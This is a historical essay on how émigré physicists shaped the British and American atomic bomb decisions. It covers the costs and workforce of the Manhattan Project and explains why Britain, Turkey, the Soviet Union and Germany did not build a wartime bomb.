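The committee's members wrote in the *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb* (1941) that they had begun with more scepticism than belief. They now thought that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of active material would be as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. For comparison, they described the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Canada, which had destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile.

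A plant that could supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and Imperial Chemical Industries estimated that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The MAUD Committee (1941) admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. The government would therefore have to spend most of the money before it knew whether the bomb worked.

Frisch and Peierls had thought that the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain because it would kill large numbers of civilians. The committee instead counted the "large moral effect", meaning the effect on enemy morale, among the bomb's chief advantages, and calculated that it would do the same damage as ordinary bombing for less money. Between the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and the committee's report, Germany had bombed British cities for months and Britain had bombed German ones. The committee kept deterrence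 as an argument for the future, since it thought that no country would risk being without such a weapon even after the war.

Churchill was "quite content with the existing explosives" but felt he should not stand in the way of improvement. In August 1941, encouraged by his scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, he became the first national leader to approve an atomic weapons programme. The programme became Tube Alloys. By then the committee's members doubted that Britain could build the plant during the war without American help.

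### Oliphant in America

The British had been sharing their findings with the Americans since the autumn of 1940, when the physicist John Cockcroft went to Washington with Tizard's mission, but had received almost no response. In August 1941 Oliphant flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar, and visited Briggs. He found that Briggs had put the MAUD papers in his safe without showing them to his committee.

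Oliphant went to a meeting of the committee. Samuel Allison, a member, later recalled Oliphant telling them to stop working on power plants and concentrate on the bomb. Oliphant said the bomb would cost $25 million and that Britain had neither the money nor the manpower, so it was up to the Americans. He then went to see Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley who was highly influential among American scientists, and Lawrence took the matter up with Compton and with James Conant, a senior official in American war research. Szilard later suggested that Congress create a medal for meddling foreigners and give the first one to Oliphant. The Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* credits Oliphant's tour with finally moving the American effort forward.

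The Americans had another source besides Oliphant. Vannevar Bush's liaison office in London had sent him a draft of the MAUD report in July, a few days after a second review by the National Academy had disappointed him. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's influence to its actual plans, drawn up by scientists whom Bush, Conant and Roosevelt respected. Einstein was more famous than any of these scientists, but his letter had contained no plans. The American government evidently wanted a definite proposal from people who were already advising an allied government on weapons.

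Bush took the matter to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. According to Xconomy's *Milestones of Innovation 4*, the president seemed to take a crash programme for granted and concentrated on who should control the bomb after the war and where to get uranium. He promised to find the money. Bush had meanwhile asked Compton for a third review, this time with specific questions about how much material a bomb would need and how destructive it would be.

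In that review, held by the National Security Archive, Compton's committee estimated that a separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million, compared with the British figure of £5 million, or about $20 million. The committee expected bombs within three or four years if every possible effort was made. The first test took place within that range, in July 1945, but at a far greater cost.

### Would the Allies have decided as early without the émigrés?

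The Nazis would not have allowed Frisch or Peierls to hold a university post, so the two could have stayed at home and made their calculation for Germany only if the Nazis had not been in power. The University of Birmingham asks what might have happened if they had done so, but it is more useful to ask how soon somebody else in Britain or the United States would have reached the same result and persuaded a government to act on it.

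The slow progress of American research suggests that it might have taken a long time. The Americans had more physicists than Britain, good measurements and access to Peierls's published formula. Yet more than a year after the memorandum, they were still concentrating on ordinary uranium, including Szilard and Fermi, who had thought about chain reactions as much as anyone. The MAUD Committee wrote that its lines of work were "likely to suggest themselves to any capable physicist", but in early 1940 they had not occurred to most of the capable physicists working on the problem.

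The committee warned that any considerable delay in 1941 would delay the bomb by the same amount. The United States tested its first bomb less than a month before Japan offered to surrender, and it planned to invade Japan in November 1945. If the decision to build had come even six months later, the war would probably have ended without the bomb, through invasion, blockade or the Soviet attack.

The delay would probably have been short, however. Chadwick was already studying the problem at Liverpool with Rotblat. Their first calculations were inconclusive, but he had the knowledge and reputation to take the work further. In early 1941 chemists at Berkeley identified plutonium, which offered a second route to a bomb, and Lawrence was pressing for more work on uranium before Oliphant arrived. In February 1942 a German army report estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of material,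 so physicists with no access to the memorandum had reached the right range within two years. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American officials would also have been much more willing to fund a speculative weapon.

A later decision also might not have delayed the bomb by the same amount, because reactor research was going ahead in America anyway and led to the plutonium in the bomb tested in July 1945. This is a reason to think the bomb depended less on Frisch and Peierls, but it is a weaker reason to think it depended less on émigrés in general, because Fermi and Szilard led much of the reactor research. Without any émigrés, the uranium and plutonium routes would probably both have been slower.

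The German report also shows that knowing roughly how much uranium was needed did not make a government build a bomb. The émigrés were unusually anxious to see one built. They knew German physics firsthand and had seen what the regime did to people like themselves, so they assumed the worst about its plans. They greatly overestimated Germany's progress, which made them more persistent. British and American scientists came to share their fear, most of them later than Szilard.

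Some of the émigrés' influence came from being kept off radar work, which left them time for other problems. Frisch and Peierls might never have made the calculation if officials had let them work on radar. Without refugees in Britain, most of the physicists able to make it would have been busy with radar. Chadwick might well have reached the same conclusion, but he would have had fewer people to help him and no Simon to design the factory.

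Lee concludes that the United States would have built the bomb before Germany with or without British help. That is very likely right, but Germany never seriously tried to build one, so the Americans could have started much later and still been first. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of Britain's project, thought the Manhattan Project would have begun months later without the MAUD Committee. The committee owed its existence to the memorandum and much of its research to refugees, so it seems reasonable to guess that the émigrés brought the decision forward by six months to a year. The gain could have been smaller if Chadwick or Lawrence had moved quickly. Even a six-month difference would probably have determined whether the bomb was ready before the war with Japan ended.

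## What the United States supplied to build the bomb

By the end of 1945 the United States had spent nearly $1.9 billion on the atomic bomb. More than four-fifths went to the industrial sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers separated uranium-235, and Hanford, Washington, where they made plutonium. Émigrés had helped convince officials that a bomb was feasible, and several held senior scientific posts on the project. The United States supplied most of the other things the project needed. *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010), adds that the Americans had an ocean on either side, while the British were fighting for survival.

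### Where the money went

The figures below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which takes them from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. The President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Anderson 1962* notes that the two historians had access to classified files, but that officials could alter their text.

| Item | Cost to end of 1945 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
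| Oak Ridge | 1,188.4 | 62.9% |
| Hanford | 390.1 | 20.6% |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103.4 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos | 74.1 | 3.9% |
| Other research and development | 69.7 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 2.0% |
| Heavy-water plants | 26.8 | 1.4% |
| Total | 1,889.6 | 100% |

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, received less than 5 per cent of the money. Together with the separate budget for research and development, it still accounted for under 8 per cent. The historian Alex Wellerstein reports in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that 73 per cent of the total went on plant rather than operations, which probably means construction and large purchases rather than wages and electricity.

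Cost is a poor guide to importance, however. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of Los Alamos, describes the laboratory as small beside the rest of the project but adds that the whole undertaking depended on its success. Without a working design, the costly uranium and plutonium from Oak Ridge and Hanford could not have been made into a bomb.

The MAUD Committee had expected a plant for separating uranium-235 to cost about $20 million. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which used the method Simon had studied, cost $512 million. By August 1945 the whole Oak Ridge site had produced enough uranium-235 for one bomb.

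Part of the expense came from paying for several methods of making bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would work. Oak Ridge had three uranium plants, each based on a different principle, while Hanford's reactors made plutonium as an alternative. The government also built heavy-water plants in case graphite proved unsuitable for the reactors, but hardly used their output during the war.

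In the summer of 1944, when the project was spending about $100 million a month, every main route to a bomb was in trouble. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge had operating problems, the diffusion plant still lacked a suitable barrier to filter the uranium gas, and Hanford was short of fuel for its reactors. A country that could afford only one of these plants would have had to choose before knowing which would work.

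### Workers, power and priority

The project had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944, less than two years after the Army took it over. Many stayed only briefly. At Hanford, contractors lost an average of 20 per cent of their construction workers each month, and a supervisor there later recalled loneliness, depression and heavy drinking. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) estimates that the contractors hired about 485,000 people up to August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. The estimate is rough because he assumed steady turnover and could not tell when the same person had been hired twice. Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at most.

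Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in August 1945, its peak month, according to records the physicist Cameron Reed examined in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*. The United States generated about 22,700 million in an average month, so Oak Ridge's share was about 0.9 per cent. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, wrote in 1987 that the share had been one-seventh, and the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* still quotes him. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that supplied the site, because Oak Ridge's lines could carry about an eighth of that agency's capacity.

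Even 0.9 per cent was an average of 269 megawatts at one site, more than four times what Simon had expected his factory to need. The Tennessee Valley Authority had nearly 1,500 megawatts of capacity in November 1942, when planning for Oak Ridge was beginning, and added another 1,000 by the end of the war. The project could therefore draw on a power system that the government had been building since the 1930s for other reasons.

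Raw materials cost $103 million, mostly for uranium but also for fluorine and very pure graphite. The electromagnetic plant needed enormous magnet coils, but weapons factories were using all the copper they could get, so the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to use instead.

The Army first gave the project a priority rating of AA-3, the same as an ordinary explosives plant. Essential weapons ranked higher, so suppliers would have served them first. Groves took charge in September 1942 and went to see Donald Nelson, head of the War Production Board. According to a summary of Groves's memoir in *Book Summaries*, he threatened to recommend abandoning the project if the board would not cooperate. Nelson let him use AAA, the emergency rating above all others.

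Groves, who had recently overseen the construction of the Pentagon, ran much of the project as a building programme. *The Manhattan Project* compares the Manhattan District to a large construction company, which bought land, signed contracts, hired workers and built them housing. Private firms did most of the work. DuPont built and operated Hanford, Union Carbide ran the diffusion plant, and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran the electromagnetic one. These companies had managers who had opened large chemical works, and very few of the refugees had experience of that kind.

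### Peak spending as a share of output

Project spending peaked in 1944 at $939.4 million, according to Hewlett and Anderson's monthly accounts, which Groves's biographer Stan Norris posted beneath Wellerstein's article on the workforce. American gross domestic product that year was about $224 billion, so the project took 0.42 per cent of output. Stine's 2009 report for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, also puts the share at 0.4 per cent, and gives the peak as 1 per cent of federal spending.

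The bomb project was a small part of a very large American war effort. By Brookings' figures, it cost less than a third as much as the tanks the United States bought. Britain's economy was roughly a fifth the size of America's, so the same spending would have taken about 2 per cent of its output when it had few workers or factories to spare.

The government also kept paying when costs rose. Stine cites an early estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but by the end of 1944 the project had spent about $1.3 billion, almost nine times as much, and had not yet produced a weapon. Few politicians could object because few knew what the money was for. The War Department discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what Stine calls essentially a "blank check".

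### Fermi, Wigner and Franck in Chicago

The Metallurgical Laboratory, a cover name for Arthur Compton's project at the University of Chicago, developed the reactors that would make plutonium. Fermi directed construction of the first in a squash court beneath the stands of the university's football field. On 2 December 1942 it produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Fermi had spent years studying neutrons, and replacing him with someone born in America would probably have caused some delay.

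Wigner led the theorists who planned the far larger reactors at Hanford. He had trained as a chemical engineer, which made him unusually good at turning physics into plans a company could build from. But he disliked DuPont's slow and careful methods and thought his own group could have managed the work faster.

DuPont turned out to be partly right. Its engineers had insisted on leaving room for more fuel than Wigner's group thought necessary. In September 1944 the first Hanford reactor started up and, within a day or so, shut down on its own because one of the products of fission was absorbing too many neutrons. The operators overcame the problem by adding fuel in the extra space. Without that space, they would have had to rebuild the reactor or accept much less plutonium, and the test of July 1945 would almost certainly have come later.

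Franck directed the laboratory's chemistry division. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of Chicago scientists, including Szilard, that urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a Japanese city. The government used the bomb without a demonstration. The émigrés had helped to start the project because they feared Germany, but they had little say in how the United States used the bomb.

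### Refugees at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer began assembling a design team in 1942, before the laboratory existed. According to Hawkins and colleagues, nine people, including the refugees Bethe, Teller and Felix Bloch, met at Berkeley that summer to discuss the theory of the bomb. They spent much of the time on Teller's idea for a hydrogen bomb, which did not become the main line of work, but they also established that the fission bomb would require a major technical effort.

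When Los Alamos opened in 1943, Oppenheimer put Bethe in charge of its Theoretical Division. Bethe had to predict how a weapon that nobody could test in advance would behave, and decide which calculations were worth his small staff's time. His deputy was Victor Weisskopf, a Viennese physicist who had studied at Göttingen. Teller also joined the division, but he preferred to keep working on the hydrogen bomb and resisted doing the calculations Bethe wanted. Peierls took over those calculations in 1944.

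Seth Neddermeyer, an American, had proposed developing implosion, a method of setting off the bomb. Hawkins and colleagues write that at first he was almost alone in thinking it better than the simpler alternative. In the autumn of 1943 John von Neumann, a visiting consultant who knew a great deal about explosions from other war work, persuaded the laboratory's leaders to take implosion more seriously. In 1944 a group under Emilio Segrè, a physicist who had lost his post under Italy's racial laws, found that Hanford's plutonium would not work with the simpler method. Implosion then became the laboratory's main task.

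Oppenheimer gave the explosives work to George Kistiakowsky. He had left Ukraine after fighting the Bolsheviks and came to America in 1926, so he was not one of the refugees from Nazi Germany.

Frisch led a group that measured how much uranium would sustain a chain reaction, the quantity he and Peierls had guessed at in Birmingham. Rotblat worked on experimental physics but left around the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had no serious bomb project. He is usually described as the only scientist who resigned on moral grounds. Most of the others stayed, including many who, like him, had joined because they feared a German bomb.

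Some refugees received their scientific training in America rather than bringing it from Germany. Lilli Hornig, whose family fled Berlin when she was a child, studied chemistry at American colleges and went on to work at Los Alamos.

### How many of the senior scientists were émigrés

*Scientific Exodus* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) counts about 100 physicists among the scholars the Emergency Committee welcomed to America. Even if all of them had worked on the bomb, they would have been less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the project's peak workforce. Counting them among the people who made the scientific and technical decisions is more informative, but no complete list of the project's senior scientists exists.

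| Group | Number | Émigrés |
|---|---|---|
| Government uranium section and its engineering board, as reorganised in late 1941 | 17 | 0 |
| Berkeley conference on bomb theory, 1942 | 9 | 3 |
| Heads of the main technical divisions at Los Alamos, 1944–45 | 7 | 2 |
| Head and group leaders of the Theoretical Division, 1945 | 9 | 4 |
| Past and future Nobel laureates on the whole project | 33 | 9 |

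The first row comes from the membership lists in Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account the government published in August 1945. Smyth was a member himself, as were Conant, Compton and Lawrence. The engineers on the board came mainly from American industry. Gregory Breit, one of the physicists, was born in the Russian Empire but moved to America as a boy.

The two division heads were Bethe and Fermi. The four in the Theoretical Division were Bethe, Weisskopf, Peierls and George Placzek, a Czech physicist. The nine laureates are Franck, Fermi, Segrè, Bloch, Wigner, Bethe, Rotblat, and Niels Bohr and his son Aage, who had fled German-occupied Denmark. Without the two Italians, Fermi and Segrè, seven remain, and Wigner's inclusion is also doubtful.

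A list of Nobel laureates is also an odd sample, because it omits Peierls, Frisch, Szilard, Teller and von Neumann and includes young Americans who did their best work long after the war. But the proportion of émigrés on it is similar to their proportion among division heads. A reasonable estimate is that émigrés made up between a fifth and a third of the leading scientists, close to half of the leading theorists, and hardly any of the engineers and managers.

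This pattern fits the strengths of American science. Gosling writes that American physicists had made their most important contributions in experimental work, where large teams had replaced individuals. The best example was Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron, a particle accelerator that uses a magnet, and adapted it to separate uranium at Oak Ridge. At Berkeley, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and colleagues including Segrè had worked out the first chemistry of plutonium. Theory was a smaller field in America, so a few first-rate refugees made a larger difference to it.

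### The British Mission

Some of the refugees reached the American project through Britain. British reports on the theory of the bomb arrived at Berkeley in the summer of 1942. Hawkins and colleagues consider the British analysis somewhat more advanced than the American at that point, and credit work by Peierls and Fuchs, both refugees from Germany, and by Boris Davison and Paul Dirac.

Cooperation was still limited. When Oppenheimer wrote to Peierls that November about the differences between their calculations, he could not mention the hydrogen bomb. Cooperation nearly stopped in 1943, because American officials saw little reason to share the results of a project they were paying for. Roosevelt and Churchill restored it with an agreement at Quebec that August, and a joint committee then arranged for many British scientists to move to American laboratories.

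Britain gave its own programme, Tube Alloys, a very high priority, but its physicists and factories were too busy with other war work for anything on the American scale. It had little choice, and in effect closed much of its programme to contribute to the larger American one.

Frisch and the British physicist Ernest Titterton were the first members of the British mission to arrive at Los Alamos, in December 1943. British officials had made Frisch a citizen within days so that he could go, though in 1940 they had not trusted him with radar work. About two dozen people eventually joined the team there, including Peierls, Rotblat and Fuchs. James Chadwick led the mission. When he moved to Washington, Peierls took charge of the Los Alamos group. Others went to Berkeley to help Lawrence with uranium separation. Gosling writes that the British sent scientists to every facility, though Hanford seems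 to have been an exception.

Niels Bohr, the team's best-known visitor, came as a consultant under the name Nicholas Baker and made several long stays at Los Alamos with his son. He found many of his former students there. According to Hawkins and colleagues, pressure to solve practical problems had led the physicists to neglect the study of fission itself, which made some of their predictions unreliable. Bohr's questions prompted new experiments that filled many of the gaps. He also got the physicists to reconsider the other ways of setting off the bomb, which confirmed the choice they had already made.

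Groves later judged the British contribution "helpful but not vital", because the team was too small to play a major part. He valued Britain's earlier encouragement much more, and doubted that there would have been a bomb to drop on Hiroshima without it. Groves was protective of his own organisation's reputation, so he may have undervalued the team at Los Alamos. But his view is consistent with the effect of the MAUD report, which changed American policy in 1941 more than two dozen scientists could once the factories were under construction.

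### Whether the émigrés built the bomb

The claim that émigrés built the bomb comes partly from how the story became public. A large proportion of the project's most famous people were refugees, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes. But Wellerstein explains that the government could release the basic physics in 1945 because scientists all over the world already knew it, while the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering stayed secret. The first official account therefore made the bomb look mainly like an achievement of physicists. Their race against Germany was also a more exciting story than the construction of large buildings.

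In his 1945 testimony to Congress, Oppenheimer deplored the tendency of scientists, himself included, to pretend that they had built the bomb with their own hands. He added that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". When Bohr saw Los Alamos and heard about the other sites, he reportedly told Teller that the Americans had turned their whole country into a factory, as he had predicted.

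As the MAUD Committee's members had suspected, the refugees could not have built the bomb in Britain during the war. More refugees would have improved the calculations, but Britain would still have lacked uranium enrichment plants like those at Oak Ridge.

The United States could probably have built a bomb without refugees on the project, if it had still decided to do so in 1941. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima depended on them least. It had the simpler design, and Lawrence's electromagnetic plant did the final enrichment of its uranium. The plutonium bomb, tested in July 1945 and dropped on Nagasaki, depended on them much more. Fermi and Wigner were central to the reactors, Segrè's group discovered that the original design would fail, and von Neumann, Bethe and Peierls helped make the replacement work. Americans such as Wheeler, Robert Serber and Richard Feynman could have done some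 of this, but they were already busy. Without the refugees, the plutonium bomb would probably have been ready months later, perhaps too late for the war, and the United States would have had only a small number of uranium bombs.

Thanks to Fuchs, scientists on the Soviet bomb project began with much of what the émigrés and their colleagues had worked out, and they also knew that such a weapon worked. This information saved time, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own mines, reactors and factories. Wellerstein cites estimates that the project took about 600,000 people, a share of the population similar to the American project's.

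## Countries that had the scientists but not the means or the will

Britain spent about £500,000 (roughly $2 million) on its atomic bomb programme in 1943, when American officials expected theirs to cost more than $1 billion in total. Yet refugees in Britain had shown that a bomb was feasible, and Churchill had been the first leader to approve one. Turkey, the Soviet Union, Palestine and Ireland also took in German-speaking scientists, and Germany itself kept Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn. None of these countries built a bomb during the war, and their reasons differed a good deal.

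### Britain's missing plant

Some British officials at first wanted Britain to build the bomb alone. Shortly before the MAUD report appeared in 1941, Frederick Lindemann told Churchill that the owner of a uranium separation plant could "dictate terms to the rest of the world". He did not want even a friendly neighbour to have that power. Brown writes that when Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought they were ahead in the science and ignored the economic realities.

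The MAUD Committee's report predicted that a bomb might be ready by the end of 1943, but a year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled men for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that a full plant could not be built in wartime. He also called Britain's early research "a dwindling asset", because the Americans would soon know everything the British could offer.

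Anderson proposed closer cooperation in August 1942, but by then the US Army was taking over the American project. Dennis Fakley, a British defence scientist, writes in *The British Mission* (1983) that the Army's security rules soon limited the exchange of information to little more than gaseous diffusion and heavy water. The British then studied the option of a wholly independent programme and concluded that it could not affect the war in Europe.

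The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 restored cooperation between Britain and the United States. Britain accepted that the United States could limit British commercial benefits from atomic energy after the war, and in return each country promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. When they exchanged progress reports, the British were astonished by the scale of the American effort. Chadwick decided that Britain should abandon any wartime project of its own and send its scientists to America.

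About 35 people joined Lawrence's team at Berkeley, and Fakley lists 19 at Los Alamos, not counting consultants. Six of the 19 headed joint groups there, and three of those six (Frisch, Peierls and George Placzek) were refugees. Britain had taken in and employed these men, but it had to send them to a richer country to finish the work.

### Turkey, Palestine and Ireland

Turkey wanted émigré scientists as professors rather than as weapons developers. On 31 July 1933 the government closed Istanbul's old university, ending its staff's contracts, and the next day it opened Istanbul University in the same buildings. *Atatürk's university reforms*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Citizendium, reports that the new university began with more than 30 émigré professors. In its first academic year they directed eight of its twelve basic science institutes and six of its seventeen clinics. History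 News Network says that Turkey offered contracts to almost 100 people. That is nearly twice the 51 émigré academics Becker and colleagues traced to Istanbul, probably because the larger figure includes other cities and kinds of staff.

The émigrés in Turkey had little equipment. In the autumn of 1933 Philipp Schwartz, who had negotiated their posts, reported that the medical faculty was short of buildings and instruments, and he found only 30 microscopes, all extremely old. They still did much of what the government had asked. The astronomers Erwin Finlay Freundlich and Wolfgang Gleissberg set up the country's first observatory and wrote an astronomy textbook in Turkish, according to Physics Today's *The unlikely haven for 1930s German scientists*. Harry Dember, who had led the physics department at Dresden's technical university, trained Turkish physicists and continued his research on how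 light frees electrons from metals.

We Refugees Archive's *In the Shadow of Important Men* describes Istanbul University as a model institution, meant to train a generation of scientists and experts for the new republic. The reform did well by that standard, but it did not give Turkey the industry to turn research into weapons. Turkey also had no urgent reason to try, since it stayed neutral until the last months of the war. We Refugees Archive's *Refuge Istanbul* explains that the émigrés were caught between the Nazi policy of expulsion and Turkish nationalism, and that most eventually left Turkey.

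Palestine and Ireland gained even less military capability. At the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Ernst Alexander and Günther Wolfsohn built up a small department of experimental physics. Britain governed Palestine at the time, so there was no local government to start a weapons programme.

Ireland attracted Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. He had left Berlin for Oxford in 1933 and then, as Physics Today recounts, made the mistake of accepting a post in Austria. After the annexation he wrote a fawning letter to Hitler, but soon fled. Éamon de Valera, the Irish prime minister and a former mathematics teacher, brought him to Dublin, where he led theoretical physics at a new research institute from 1940. His 1943 lectures there, published as *What Is Life?*, influenced several of the founders of molecular biology. Ireland was neutral and had little heavy industry,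 but it could support Schrödinger's work because theoretical physics required little equipment.

### Arthur von Hippel's three hosts

Arthur von Hippel, a German physicist, worked in Turkey, Denmark and the United States within three years. He had earned his doctorate under James Franck at Göttingen and married Franck's daughter. He left Germany after Hitler took power because his wife was of Jewish descent and he opposed the regime. By 1934 he had a post in Istanbul. He then spent a year at Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, and in 1936 he accepted an invitation from MIT's president, Karl Compton.

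In 1940 von Hippel founded MIT's Laboratory for Insulation Research, which worked with the Radiation Laboratory on materials for radar. At microwave frequencies an electric field reverses billions of times a second, and the molecules of many insulators absorb energy as the field pulls them back and forth. A material that works well in a power cable can therefore weaken a radar signal, or overheat and fail. Engineers needed measurements to choose the right materials. The laboratory's results stayed secret until the war ended. President Truman's government gave von Hippel a certificate of merit in 1948.

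Only the last of von Hippel's three hosts used him for war work, but his career is not a clean natural experiment because much else changed too. When he was in Istanbul, Britain had not yet begun to develop radar, and Europe was at peace. In his four years at MIT before his laboratory existed, he mostly studied electrical discharges in gases. Turkey would still have been neutral if he had stayed until 1940. He also moved because a rich university wanted him. Colleagues without such an invitation may have been less suited to war work, or just less well known, and a single career can't show which.

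### Arrests in the Soviet Union

Unlike Turkey and Ireland, the Soviet Union had the means to use émigré scientists. Its government was rapidly building heavy industry and spending freely on weapons, and it had excellent physicists of its own. It gave posts to émigrés, some of whom were communists. But during the Great Purge, which was at its worst in 1937 and 1938, the secret police treated foreign connections as evidence of spying.

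Hans Hellmann, who had lost his post in Hanover because his wife was Jewish, joined a research institute in Moscow and in 1937 published one of the first textbooks on quantum chemistry. The police arrested him in March 1938 and shot him that May. Fritz Noether, a mathematician and the brother of Emmy Noether, moved from Breslau to the Siberian city of Tomsk. The police arrested him in 1937, a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for spying for Germany, and the authorities shot him in September 1941. The Soviet Supreme Court cleared his name in 1988.

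Neither the Soviet Union nor Germany made much use of Fritz Houtermans, a physicist and communist who went to a leading institute in Kharkov. The Soviet police arrested him in December 1937, tortured him into a confession, and handed him to the Gestapo in 1940. The physicist Max von Laue helped get him out of prison and into a private laboratory in Berlin. There, in August 1941, Houtermans outlined a reactor that could produce plutonium, but the German authorities did nothing with the idea.

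Scientists in the Soviet Union risked their lives whether or not they had come from abroad. The police also shot Lev Shubnikov, one of the best Soviet physicists at Kharkov.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, although it had wasted the talents of the émigré scientists it had taken in. It had Soviet physicists, a vast state programme, and secrets passed on by Klaus Fuchs, a German émigré who worked on the bomb in Britain and the United States.

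### Germany's uranium project

Germany expelled many of its physicists but kept Otto Hahn, the discoverer of fission, Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best theorists, and a large chemical industry. Officials called a first meeting on uranium in April 1939, and the army took over the work in September, when the war began. Heisenberg was the most important scientist in the project, which was known informally as the Uranium Club. At its largest it employed about 70 scientists, of whom about 40 spent more than half their time on it. They worked in several institutes, whose directors largely chose their own research.

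*How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the German project's whole budget at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. It argues that Germany never started a programme to build a bomb, and so did not fail to build one.

In December 1941, with the army in trouble in Russia, the German government ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time to be used in the war. Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, handed the uranium work over to a civilian body. The scientists then needed new backers, and had to convince officials that they were worth more in the laboratory than at the front. According to the historian Walker, Heisenberg told political leaders in a talk that uranium-235 and plutonium would be explosives "of utterly unimaginable effect". He argued that Germany had to continue the work because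 the Americans were probably working on a bomb, but he did not promise one in time for the war.

Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the physicists in June 1942. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* reports that Heisenberg was sceptical and that Germany therefore abandoned the idea of a bomb. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes Speer's later recollection that the physicists "didn't want to put much into it". Speer kept supporting reactor work, but the scientists had still not achieved a chain reaction when the war ended.

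### What the scientists said at Farm Hall

In the summer of 1945 the British interned ten German scientists, including Heisenberg and Hahn, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge with microphones hidden in its walls. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker uses the transcripts to trace how the group came to explain its failure. When the BBC announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, Heisenberg first suggested that the story came from "some dilettante in America". Once the scientists believed the news, they argued about whether they could have built a bomb themselves.

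Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 the German physicists would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men, which was close to the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. His colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker gave a more flattering explanation, that the physicists had not wanted to succeed. Hahn said at once that he did not believe this, though he was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, told another colleague that the explanation was absurd, since Weizsäcker could speak only for himself.

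Von Laue, who had taken no part in the uranium work, gave both explanations in a letter to his son in America. He wrote that the physicists could never have got the men or the money, and that basically none of them had wanted to give Hitler such a weapon. The transcripts are valuable because the scientists mostly spoke freely. But they had just lost a war and a scientific race, and they were already thinking about how former friends abroad would judge them.

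### Why Germany did not build a bomb

The loss of talent is the most obvious explanation for Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb, and the country had certainly lost people who could have helped. Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle was that nobody in Germany wrote anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials never had a sound basis for a decision. Germany might have had that paper if it had not driven out Frisch and Peierls.

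The physicists who stayed in Germany were good enough to write a memorandum like Frisch and Peierls's. The two men had needed only a few days and no equipment, and had learned physics from many of the same teachers as those who stayed. Within about ten days of the Hiroshima news, Heisenberg gave his fellow internees a much better account of how the bomb worked than he had before. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* says that he calculated the necessary amount of uranium correctly, while Walker says his figure was still inaccurate. Hans Bethe, Heisenberg's counterpart at Los Alamos, concluded that Heisenberg could have found the answer during the war if he had tried.

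Expulsion could still have mattered by leaving Germany with fewer nuclear physicists. In early 1940 most capable physicists in Britain and America had not thought of the Birmingham calculation either. If only a few in a hundred were likely to think of it, having fewer physicists made it less likely that anyone in Germany would. Those who remained also had less reason to consider it, since they were not refugees afraid of an enemy bomb.

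Peierls put more weight on scientific error. In an article quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age*, he wrote that the Germans overestimated the difficulties because they had never carefully estimated how much material a bomb would need. He also mentioned their mistaken measurement of graphite, probably caused by samples containing traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons.

The army's report of February 1942 estimated 10 to 100 kilograms, which seems to contradict Peierls, but Popp and colleagues found no real work on bomb physics behind it, only early ideas from Heisenberg and a colleague about an exploding reactor. The report also praised plutonium as an explosive, an idea Weizsäcker had drawn from the American paper of June 1940 that Chadwick wanted to suppress. Its technical chapters showed no research on plutonium in the year and a half since. Such mistakes and gaps are common in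 new research, but they did lasting damage in Germany because so few people were checking one another's work and no official demanded answers.

The German authorities chose not to demand a weapon from the army's uranium project. General Karl Becker, the head of Army Ordnance and a trained chemist, had set up the project. He killed himself in April 1940 after the high command blamed his office for an ammunition shortage. His successor, Emil Leeb, had no scientific background, and the official who ran the project day to day held the lowest rank open to an academic. By late June 1940 Germany had defeated France in six weeks, and a new weapon that might take years seemed unnecessary.

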